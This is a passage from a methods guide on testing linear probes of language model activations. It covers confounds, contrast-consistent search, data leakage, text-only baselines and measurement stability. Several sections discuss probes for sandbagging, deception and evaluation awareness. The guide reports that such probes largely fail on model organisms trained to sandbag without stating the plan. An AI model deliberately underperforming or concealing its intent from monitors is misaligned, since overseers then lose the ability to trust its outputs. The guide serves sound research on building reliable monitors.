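Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other removes anything that adds the same vector to both, such as a shared topic. The researcher can then count how often the positive member scores above its partner. Averaging the differences over all pairs also gives a direction without any fitting.

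Shuffling also has to keep the pairs intact. She picks a random half of the pairs, swaps which member counts as positive, recomputes the direction and scores it again. Noël applied a similar test, randomly deciding whether to flip each pair, to published evaluation-awareness scores for four Qwen2.5 models under two prompt formats. The directions from flipped pairs reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. They scored this high partly because the published method reports the best layer, and partly because the scoring prompts were easy to separate by their wording. Noël doesn't conclude that the models lack a representation of being tested.

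Pairs often come from templates, such as "The ___ sleeps". If the training and test sentences share a template, a probe can learn something particular to that wording and still pass. The researcher should therefore hold out whole templates for testing. Both members of a pair should also fall on the same side of the split, since otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of the training sentences. For example, Devbunova's standard probe was almost perfect on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, and the problem appeared only on combinations that were not in its training data.

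Fixing a difference between conditions can introduce new ones. In some of Devbunova's rewritten requests, the rewriting model had filled in answers. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests with these answers present and 94% to 95% without them, so the answers had been hiding part of the format effect.

In *Rift* (2026), the prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers because they included role-play instructions. Because its measure depends on sequence length, *Rift* equalised the lengths by adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the shorter prompts. The measure still separated lies from honest answers on all 20 facts tested in one small model, and the paper concludes that this gap reflects deception. The test rules out length, but the gap could still come from the role-play instructions, which only the lie prompts contained, or from the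 filler, which was added only to the honest prompts. The strictest match keeps every token identical and varies only the model's state.

### Contrast-consistent search

Some properties have no trustworthy labels. A dataset of true and false statements records what people believe, and a model may represent something else. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022 to find a "truth" direction without labels, using only matched pairs and the logic of negation.

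CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" ($x^+$) and one in "No" ($x^-$). It records an activation for each, then rescales the "Yes" group and the "No" group separately, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe turns each activation into a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the following loss, summed over all questions:

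$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to about one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when at least one is near zero, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method still needs labels at the end to decide which side of the probe counts as "true".

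*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that this loss doesn't single out truth. A probe can score perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. If the probe gives $p(x^+) = 1$ and $p(x^-) = 0$ when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms are zero for every question. The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so the researchers tested separately whether it does.

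"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using prompts that asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. Half the prompts, chosen at random, ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. CCS results varied with the random starting point, and a substantial number of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, also picked up the planted word when applied to the within-pair differences.

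Subtracting one member of a pair from the other removes only what the planted word adds equally to both activations. The word is the same in both members, but the model evidently combined it with the preceding label, so the difference between "positive" and "negative" depended on which word followed. Matched pairs don't protect against a confound that interacts with the contrast in this way.

A more realistic distractor had a similar effect. The researchers added a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this result also has a confound, because the probes may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the label at the end. In another experiment, Alice was known to give wrong answers about companies, and almost half of the CCS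 probes reproduced her wrong answers on those texts, while PCA mostly gave the right ones.

Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still in the activations, but the unsupervised methods had found whatever was most prominent there. CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more than their accuracies would predict, which suggests that the logic of negation contributes little. Other critics had reached related conclusions, including Fabien Roger, who constructed several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy.

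Burns argued in 2022 that only a few features of a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many groups and people would help a model predict internet text. The planted-word test is useful whichever side is right, since anyone proposing a new unsupervised method can run it.

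### Balancing negation

Negation can also be a confound, because a probe can score well by detecting the word "not" if it appears more often in false or harmful statements than in true or safe ones. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, AAAI 2026) tested CCS on 16 models with pairs of statements designed to control for this. Each pair has a harmful and a safe statement on the same subject. In some pairs, the safe statement is a rephrasing, as in "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In others, one statement negates the other, so that a sentence calling a group "inferior" becomes "not inferior".

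One dataset has 1,250 statements, all from negated pairs. About 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones contain "not", so a probe that detected only this word would be right about 53% of the time. A control dataset replaces every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

Each statement appears with "Yes" and with "No", which gives four probe scores per pair. The contradiction index combines them as follows:

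$$\text{CI} = p(\text{safe, yes})\,p(\text{harmful, yes}) + p(\text{safe, no})\,p(\text{harmful, no})$$

This measure is high when the probe indicates agreement with both statements or rejection of both. "Yes" scores of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, with "No" scores of 0.08 and 0.86, give 0.20. The other measure, polar consistency, compares "Yes" after the safe statement with "No" after the harmful one, and "No" after the safe one with "Yes" after the harmful one. It is half the sum of the squared differences, made negative if the preferred statement changes with the ending. Small positive values are best, but a probe that gives 0.5 to everything scores zero, so the measure is of little use without the accuracy.

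On the larger models, switching from negated pairs to a mix of negated and rephrased pairs changed polar consistency by 0.030 and the contradiction index by 0.073 on average. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues take this as evidence that the measures reflect knowledge encoded in the model. The control makes it unlikely that the probe only detects "not", since the dataset is too well balanced for that to succeed, or that it relies on the remaining words, since the swap should then have had no effect.

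The probe could still be detecting how offensive or socially acceptable the whole statement is, rather than what the model believes. The comparison also includes only models on which the probe reached at least 62.5% accuracy somewhere, so it describes the cases where CCS worked. Among the small models, only 19% of layers reached that level.

### Partial correlation

Some confounds can't be matched in advance because the model itself produces them. A researcher can write two prompts of equal length, but she can't easily write two that leave the model equally confident. She can measure its confidence, however, and remove the effect statistically. If $x$ is the probe's score, $y$ the quantity it should predict and $z$ the confound, the partial correlation is

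$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation between a probe's score $x$ and its target $y$, controlling for a confound $z$, is the correlation between the errors left after predicting $x$ and $y$ separately from $z$ with straight lines. For example, if the score has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, and confidence has a correlation of 0.7 with the score and 0.6 with the target, the partial correlation controlling for confidence is only 0.14. This method removes only straight-line relationships with measured confounds, and a badly measured confound will leave some of its effect behind.

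Carmichael used this method to test whether activations reveal that a model is predicting the next token badly. The target was the loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The output already provides some evidence of this, because a model that gives no token a high probability is more likely to be wrong. Carmichael therefore controlled for the highest probability the model gave to any token, and also for the size of the activation vector, using ranks instead of raw values.

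With the two controls applied, the correlation between the probe and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 for the smallest GPT-2 model. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). When a small neural network that could capture curved relationships was used with the same controls, a correlation of 0.319 remained on GPT-2, so the remaining signal wasn't due to assuming linear relationships. Many published probes for errors and hallucinations lack such controls, and their scores may overstate how much information the activations provide beyond the output.

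The remaining signal varied greatly between models. The Pythia models share the same training data and nearly the same training procedure but differ in size and shape. In three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, the partial correlation was about 0.10, while in six others it was between 0.21 and 0.38. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a model with one billion parameters had one of the higher correlations, even though its size falls between those of the three models with low correlations. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, one of these three, the correlation fell from 0.314 after 1,000 training steps to 0.106 at the end, even as the model's predictions improved.

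The paper's title attributes the difference to architecture, but the evidence for that is weaker. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the effects of layer count and head count can't be separated. Carmichael reports p = 0.036 for the gap between two collapsed sizes and six healthy ones, but that figure is valid only if Carmichael chose the 24-layer, 16-head group before seeing the scores. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B share the same basic shape but scored 0.313 and 0.093, so training matters too.

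### Controlling for too much

Matching prompts closely on length can leave few examples. When *Beyond Fixed Directions* paired each maths problem with a factual question of almost the same length, only 20 examples remained. With ten of each kind, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.13 under chance, and a single test chosen beforehand would need to reach roughly 0.72 to be distinguishable from chance. The remaining examples may also be unrepresentative, since they have to be unusually short maths problems or unusually long factual questions. Devbunova sorted prompts into 30 length bands and drew equal numbers from each. This looser method matched the overall distribution of lengths and kept 1,076 prompts per set.

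A more serious problem is that a control can remove part of the property under test. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) removed a direction associated with empathy from a Gemma model's activations, which also made the model's replies about 34 words shorter. Length may be a mediator here, meaning a step through which the intervention has its effect. If the model shows less empathy partly by writing less, adjusting for length subtracts a real part of the result. After adjustment for length and prompt, one drop in empathy scored by a judge model largely disappeared, but a drop scored by a separate classifier remained.

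Confidence raises the same question in Carmichael's study. Adding a control for the spread of the model's probabilities over all possible tokens lowered the GPT-2 result from 0.289 to 0.211. These controls are right for building a monitor, because anyone can already read the output probabilities. But they may be wrong for testing whether a model represents its own likely errors. A model that represents an error as likely would presumably also become less confident, so controlling for confidence removes some of the evidence.

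Format may be part of the property under test in Devbunova's experiment too. A multiple-choice layout is a good reason to suspect a test, so a model may mistake a user's request in that layout for one. If so, the probe that classified 94.5% of those requests as tests was reading the model's state correctly, and the training that reduced the figure to 7.2% made the probe miss that state. Devbunova's labels record where each prompt came from, so they can't show whether the model took the requests for tests.

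## Does the answer leak in from the text or the data?

Leakage is any way of getting the right answer without reading the internal state the study claims to read. Balancing length, topic and format between conditions doesn't always prevent it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations reveal sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. She gets the model to sandbag with the system prompt "Answer these questions incorrectly" and trains a probe to separate these runs from honest ones. The probe may score well only because the activations encode the word "incorrectly", which anyone could have read in the prompt.

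### Words that give the label away

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured how much probes depend on textual evidence when detecting sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. This evidence appeared in places such as the system prompt and the model's written reasoning. Filtering out those tokens lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

They also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a particular behaviour, to show bias or sandbagging without ever mentioning it. On these models the probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging they scored 0.51, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.89.

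Filtering can remove more than leakage. A model that writes "I'll pick a wrong answer here" may also represent that plan in its activations at the same sentence, so dropping those tokens may drop that representation too. Filtering can also miss leakage if the researcher only excludes the activations at those tokens from the probe, because later activations still draw on the tokens and can carry the same information. Deleting the words and running the model again prevents this, but the model may then stop sandbagging.

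Model organisms avoid this problem because their behaviour comes from training rather than from an instruction in the text. But a model that has learned to answer certain questions wrongly may not represent any intention to do so, in which case a probe would have no such representation to detect.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious intent in prompts. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which is far below chance. The probe now usually ranked harmless prompts as more malicious than malicious ones, so reversing its output would give an AUROC above 0.90. The result shows that the probe depended on those words, but not that the remaining activations lack information about the label. The paper proposes training on pairs of harmless and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary, which helped in a small pilot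 study.

### Answers that differ in how they were written

Leakage is also common in research on hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the source material doesn't support. Many benchmarks supply a true answer and a false one for each question, and another language model often wrote the false one. Researchers feed each answer through the target model as if the model had written it (teacher forcing) and train a probe on the activations. If the true and false answers differ in length or phrasing, the probe can tell them apart by writing style.

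In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods across six datasets. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT generated the answer pairs, a simple measure of word overlap between the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using activations. Their probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the target model wrote its own answers.

This comparison is imperfect because the overlap measure uses the reference answer, which a detector in real use wouldn't have. A model's own mistakes may also be harder to spot than mistakes ChatGPT made on purpose, so part of the fall from 0.96 to 0.62 may reflect a harder task. On HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat as freely generated text, two supervised probes still reached 0.91. They describe the overlap measure as near chance on such data, but it scores 0.77 on HaluBench in their own results, so the probes' advantage there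 is about 0.14.

A detector can also fail to use the material it is supposed to check. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a question using retrieved documents, and a grounding detector should tell whether those documents support the answer. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested whether probes use the documents by giving the model the answer alone, the question and answer, or the question, documents and answer. If a probe works equally well without the documents, it can't be comparing the answer with them.

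On PHANTOM, a dataset of questions about long financial documents, their probe reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.97 with the full input. On this metric, random guessing scores the share of answers that are hallucinated. The answer alone gave 80.6% of the improvement over that baseline. If half the answers were hallucinated, for example, guessing would score 0.5 and the answer alone about 0.88.

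The answer-only score could have come from a fault in the procedure, so Magata and Shimomura ran two controls. One replaced the answers with hashes, meaningless strings computed from the original text. Identical answers still produce identical hashes, so a probe could still succeed by relying on repeated answers, but not by relying on natural wording. The other shuffled the labels. Together, the controls indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers.

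The documents added a little on PHANTOM, and Magata and Shimomura call it a mixed case, not a pure artefact. The size of the problem depended on who wrote the answers. When the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the false ones, a probe given only the answer did almost as well as one given the full input. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote short answers, the answer-only probe did much worse. A high score on PHANTOM is therefore weak evidence that a probe checks answers against documents. The audit doesn't show that a text classifier would have done as well, because the answer-only probe still read activations.

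### The same person in training and test data

Suppose a dataset contains ten questions about Marie Curie, and the researcher assigns questions to training and test data at random. If the model answers most of the Curie questions correctly, a probe can learn to score anything about Curie as correct. It will then do well on the Curie questions in the test data without detecting whether each answer is correct. A grouped split prevents this by putting all the questions about one person in either the training data or the test data.

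*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared the two kinds of split on a dataset of questions about scientists. It used a small neural network and a method called exact perturbation to detect hallucinations in three models.

| Model | Neural network, grouped | Neural network, random | Exact perturbation, grouped | Exact perturbation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
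| Mistral | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Qwen | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |

The two methods look about equally good with random splits, but exact perturbation is clearly better with grouped splits, so the leak would have changed the choice of method. The grouped scores came from cross-validation and the random ones from a single test set. This difference may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because exact perturbation's score barely changed when its evaluation changed in a similar way.

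Leakage between training and test data can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset of nearly identical pairs, in which one example has a conflict between the given text and the model's memory and the other does not. A random split often put one example in the training data and the other, with the opposite label, in the test data. The probe gave the test example the label it had learned for the training example, so its accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping both members of each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 0.56. A researcher who used the leaky scores to choose a layer could have rejected a good layer.

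Keeping all variants of a problem in the same fold doesn't always change scores much. When *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) repeated its error-detection tests this way, AUROC changed by no more than 0.003 for any of its five models, so memorised problems and templates can't explain its near-perfect scores.

The researcher has to decide what counts as a group, based on what a probe could recall. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) groups the data by question. Its author reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because each source item produced several rows, and a random split scattered them across the training and test sets. The newer paper also resamples whole questions when computing confidence intervals, because several answers to one question are not independent evidence.

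Studies of word meaning may have to group the data by word. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) probes relations such as the one between "body" and "leg". If that pair is in the training data, no pair containing "body", "bodies", "leg" or "legs" can appear in the test data. This leaves less data, because every pair with one word assigned to training and the other to testing must be discarded.

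### Choosing a text-only reader

Grouped splits don't help when the words that give away the label recur across groups. If every sandbagging prompt contains "incorrectly", the held-out prompts will contain it too. The remedy is to train a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses only the text, with the same labels and splits, and compare its score with the probe's.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this by replacing the activations with counts of short character sequences from the input text. It weights the counts by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to sequences found in many of the texts. The classifier and the score stay the same.

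Even a capable language model can miss the leak if it reads the text without training examples. In *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, trained TF-IDF classifiers predicted the labels from the questions alone, with scores between 0.80 and 0.97 on four tests. GPT-4.1 mini, which read the questions without training examples, showed no such ability. Labelled examples reveal quirks in a dataset that are hard to guess otherwise. The probe is trained on labelled examples, so the text-only reader needs them too.

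Even a trained classifier can miss part of the leak. On the question set where the classifier scored 0.80, ranking the questions by the recipe used to construct them scored 0.97. The text can therefore reveal the answer even when the text-only score is low.

The best text-only reader can also be very simple. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had language models write the conclusions of logical arguments, then tried to predict which conclusions were correct. For a model with four billion parameters, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, gave an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for probes on the activations. The visible features predicted correctness well because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions.

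### Why an unlimited reader would always match the probe

A model computes its activations from the text and its own weights. A reader who knew both and had unlimited ability could recompute the activations, apply the probe and get the same score, so no probe could outscore that reader.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* makes a similar argument with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a fixed model, no computation on a text can increase the text's mutual information with a label:

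$$I(\text{activations};\ \text{label}) \le I(\text{text};\ \text{label})$$

If every text produces different activations, which the paper considers a mild assumption, then under this definition the activations reveal exactly as much about grammar as the sentence does. Researchers don't need an experiment to find out how much that is, so the paper suggests studying how easily a reader can extract the information instead.

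A text-only baseline compares how well two models predict the label, one from the text and the other from the activations. Both models have limited ability and limited training data, so the comparison doesn't test whether the text determines the label.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information in a way that takes the reader's computational limits into account. In its example, a set of encrypted messages contains all the information about an opponent's plans by the standard definition, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. Someone who can't break the code still learns nothing from them. Decryption adds no mutual information, but it makes the information usable.

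To define usable information, the researcher first chooses a set of permitted readers $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers. A reader assigns a probability to each possible label, and its loss on one case is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label. A reader that is certain and right has a loss of 0 bits, while a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of 1 bit. Usable information is the reduction in loss that the input makes possible:

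$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average loss that any permitted reader can achieve without seeing the input $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest with $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted $\mathcal{V}$, computation can create usable information. For example, a linear classifier may be unable to recognise sarcasm in a film review from word counts, but may succeed with activations from a middle layer because the model's earlier layers have already done computation that the classifier can't do.

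### How much the activations add to the text

Subtracting a text-only classifier's score from the probe's score can give the wrong answer, because the two may succeed on different cases. Suppose a researcher has 100 film reviews, half of them positive. Fifty use plain words such as "dreadful", so the text-only classifier can label them correctly. The other fifty are sarcastic, and the classifier does no better than chance on them. The probe can identify the labels from the activations for thirty of the sarcastic reviews and none of the plain ones.

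| What the reader sees | Reviews it settles | Reviews it guesses | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Text | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Activations | 30 | 70 | 0.7 |
| Text and activations | 80 | 20 | 0.2 |

Reading the activations instead of the text raises the loss by 0.2 bits, which makes them look inferior. Adding them to the text lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.2 bits, a gain of 0.3. This gain is the conditional usable information:

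$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{activations} \to \text{label} \mid \text{text}) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{label} \mid \text{text}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{label} \mid \text{text, activations})$$

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced this measure in *Conditional probing*, along with a way to estimate it. They train one probe on the baseline features joined to the activations, and another on the same features joined to zeros. The estimate is the difference between the two probes' losses on separate evaluation data.

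Hewitt and colleagues tested Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that ELMo's first layer does better than its second on parts of speech because word identity is easier to read there. When they subtracted the score for context-free word vectors, the first layer had 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. When they instead gave those vectors to both probes, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's apparent deficit therefore arose because word identity is harder to read from it.

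The size of the gain depends on how strong the text reader is. If a stronger reader could settle 90 of the 100 film reviews from the text, the activations could add at most 0.1 bits, even though the target model had not changed. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) shows the same effect in real data. Its baseline used the prompt, the answer, the model's output probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers, so it was harder to beat than text alone.

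On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, this baseline predicted Llama-3.1-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.747, and adding activations raised the AUROC to 0.806. The baseline had left out the explanation that Llama usually wrote with its choice. When Li and colleagues included it, the baseline's AUROC rose to 0.769, and the gain from activations fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

In their other task, the model had to recall the catalogue identifier for a security weakness or an attack technique, and an error meant inventing one that doesn't exist. A probe on Llama's activations had a much higher AUROC than on the multiple-choice questions (0.915, compared with 0.792), but it added only 0.004 to the baseline's 0.971. This gain was smaller than the 0.039 on the multiple-choice questions mostly because the baseline was already close to a perfect score. The two gains closed similar shares of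 the remaining distance, about 14% here and 17% on the multiple-choice questions. A gain in AUROC is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the baseline.

### What a text-only match rules out

If a simple word-count classifier predicts sandbagging as well as the probe does, the probe's score is no longer evidence that it detects a state the text doesn't reveal. The model may represent both a plan to fail and the word "incorrectly", but if the two always occur together in the dataset, the researcher can't tell which one the probe detects. Separating them requires cases such as prompts with the same vocabulary but different intent, or models that sandbag without saying so. The same doubt applies to verbalisers, which may answer by recovering nearby input text from the activations. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that verbalisers can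 succeed on common benchmarks without access to the target model's internals.

Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, tested only on argument structures absent from the probe's training data. Two text-only baselines scored lower, with 0.759 for word overlap between premises and conclusion and 0.642 for a classifier using a separate text-embedding model.

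Some of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. When the researchers removed the premises from the input, a probe on the resulting activations still scored 0.817. They also tested invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones but swapped the roles, such as "B supervises A" instead of "A supervises B". On these, the score was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. This difference is good evidence that the small model had computed something about how the premises bear on the conclusion.

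Qwen3-4B, a larger model in the same family, answered 93.2% of the same questions correctly from the text alone, compared with 89.8% for the probe on the small model's activations. The larger model did its own reasoning, so its score doesn't weaken the evidence that the small model had done some of the reasoning too. But it would refute a claim that the small model's activations contained information that couldn't be worked out from the text.

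The choice of text reader should therefore depend on the claim. To test whether the model has computed something, the researcher should compare the probe with a text reader about as simple as the probe. To test whether the information is available only from the model's internals, she should compare the probe with the strongest text reader she can get, and that reader should see everything the model saw, including any system prompt.

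A probe can still be an efficient way to detect a behaviour when a text-only baseline performs as well. The target model has already computed its activations, so the probe adds very little computation, while a second language model that reads every conversation can need as much compute as the first. A probe that matches that second model is useful even if it only detects words. But if a word-count classifier does equally well, the probe saves no compute, and the classifier doesn't need access to the activations.

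The claim also applies only to text like the test data. A company could reasonably use the sandbagging probe that scored 0.89 to flag conversations in which a model mentions its plan, but shouldn't rely on it for models that don't mention one. Probes scored 0.51 on the model organisms trained not to mention their plans.

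## Does the signal stay the same when the analysis or the data change?

A probe can beat shuffled labels and a text-only reader and still score well only because of choices the researcher happened to make, such as the random seed, the layer, the tokens to average and the dataset. Another researcher could reasonably have chosen differently. A signal is stable if it persists when these choices change. The researcher can test this by changing one choice at a time and repeating the measurement.

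| What she changes | Why the result might change | What she measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The fit or the data split depends on chance | Spread of scores over several seeds |
| Half of the data | The direction reflects particular examples | Cosine similarity between directions learned on separate halves |
| Prompt wording | The probe relies on a phrase | Cosine similarity between directions from different prompts |
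| Layer | Information appears, changes form or fades with depth | Scores at every layer, on the original data and on new data |
| Token positions averaged | Averaging mixes the signal with other content | Whether the same edit to the text moves the score the same way |
| Dataset | The probe has learned a quirk of one dataset | A train-on-one, test-on-another table, with any change of sign |
| Training checkpoint | Training adds, moves or removes the signal | Scores of an old probe and a refitted one at each checkpoint |

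The cosine similarity of two directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

### Seeds, halves and prompts

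The easiest check is to retrain the probe with a different seed. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, trained each of its probes with three seeds. Accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B Instruct was 0.625 with all three, but on the base version of Gemma-4 E4B it was 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625. A single run on Gemma could have given any of these results.

Changing the seed can affect a probe's score much more when the probe is tested on a different dataset. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) probed eleven models for whether an answer is correct, with seeds that also controlled the data splits. The standard deviation of the scores across seeds was below 0.02 for ten of the models, but it rose to about 0.20 when probes for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B were tested on a different dataset. Researchers who claim that a probe transfers should therefore vary the seed in the transfer test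 too.

Splitting the data checks whether another sample would have given the same direction. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, tested this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They paired pleased and annoyed messages on the same topic and divided the topics into two halves. In each half, they averaged the activation differences between paired messages to get a direction, then took the cosine between the two directions. They repeated this for 100 random divisions, keeping each topic within one half so that shared topics couldn't inflate the agreement.

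When computed from the final token's activation, the average cosine ranged across the four models from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa, and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Gemma 4 E2B had the lowest average, 0.101, though a probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of the Yoruba messages correctly. When Said and colleagues changed which topics they used to choose the layer and which they used to measure agreement, that average ranged from −0.117 to 0.275, so these data barely determine a direction.

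A probe can stay accurate even when its direction changes, because many directions separate the same examples. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fitted probes with 2,049 parameters to 64 training examples, and warns that such a probe may classify well while its direction is noisy. It checks for this with a bootstrap, resampling the training pairs with replacement and refitting the probe 200 times. It counts the direction as stable if the mean cosine with the original exceeds 0.8. Each resample reuses most of the original pairs, so 0.8 is easier to reach than it would be between probes fitted to separate halves of the data.

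An unstable direction is acceptable if the only goal is to flag annoyed messages, but not if researchers plan to steer the model along it or have a verbaliser describe it, because different topics in the data would have produced a different vector.

High agreement isn't sufficient either. For Yoruba text in AfroLlama, a model for African languages, the most consistent direction under averaging over all tokens had an agreement of 0.943, but it was almost identical to a direction for sentence length (cosine 0.997). Said and colleagues caught this with a rule that excluded any layer where this overlap reached 0.15.

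Varying the fitting method is also worthwhile. In all 23 comparisons that Said and colleagues could make, differences of means agreed better across halves of the data than the weights of logistic regression probes did. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions that five types of probe find for the same behaviour, and treats a cosine well below 1 as a sign that the probes found different directions.

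An average can hide disagreement between prompts. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) computed an English-to-French direction from 30 sentence pairs and measured the mean cosine among the 30 individual directions. Agreement peaked at layer 1, and the paper treats the direction as meaningful only up to layer 5. At the last layer, activations still appeared to line up with the averaged direction, even though the individual directions no longer agreed. Verbalisers that answer questions are also sensitive to how the question is worded.

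### How noise hides a real effect

An unstable measurement can make a real relationship look weak or absent. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the cases, with noise making up the rest. A researcher can estimate it by measuring the same cases twice and correlating the results. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how noise in two measurements shrinks the correlation between them:

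$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}$$

This shrinkage is called attenuation. Suppose a model represents how likely it is to be wrong, and this quantity has a true correlation of 0.5 with how much the model hedges in its answers. The researcher puts each question to the model in two wordings and finds that the probe's scores for the two have a correlation of only 0.36. Two graders rate the hedging, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.64. The correlation she should expect to see is

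$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.36 \times 0.64} = 0.5 \times 0.48 = 0.24$$

With 50 questions, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level. If both measurements were perfect, she would detect the effect in about 96% of such studies. With the noise, she would detect it in about 39% and would usually conclude that the probe is unrelated to hedging. To detect it 80% of the time, she needs about 134 questions, compared with 29 if the measurements were perfect.

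Even measurements with good reliability can make a correlation look weaker than it is. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give an example where both measurements have a reliability of 0.6, which is good by common guidelines in psychology. A true correlation of 0.5 then appears as 0.3, and the required sample size rises from 29 to 84.

Probes usually compare two classes, and Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, derive the matching formula for groups whose membership is known without error:

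$$\delta_{\text{observed}} = \delta_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the two group means in standard deviations. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, a $\delta$ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. A reliability of 0.25 halves $\delta$ to 0.5, and the AUROC falls to 0.64. In the earlier search over 320 combinations of layer and token, with 100 test reviews, the best AUROC had to exceed about 0.71. At this reliability, a signal that a clean measurement would have revealed would usually fall below that threshold.

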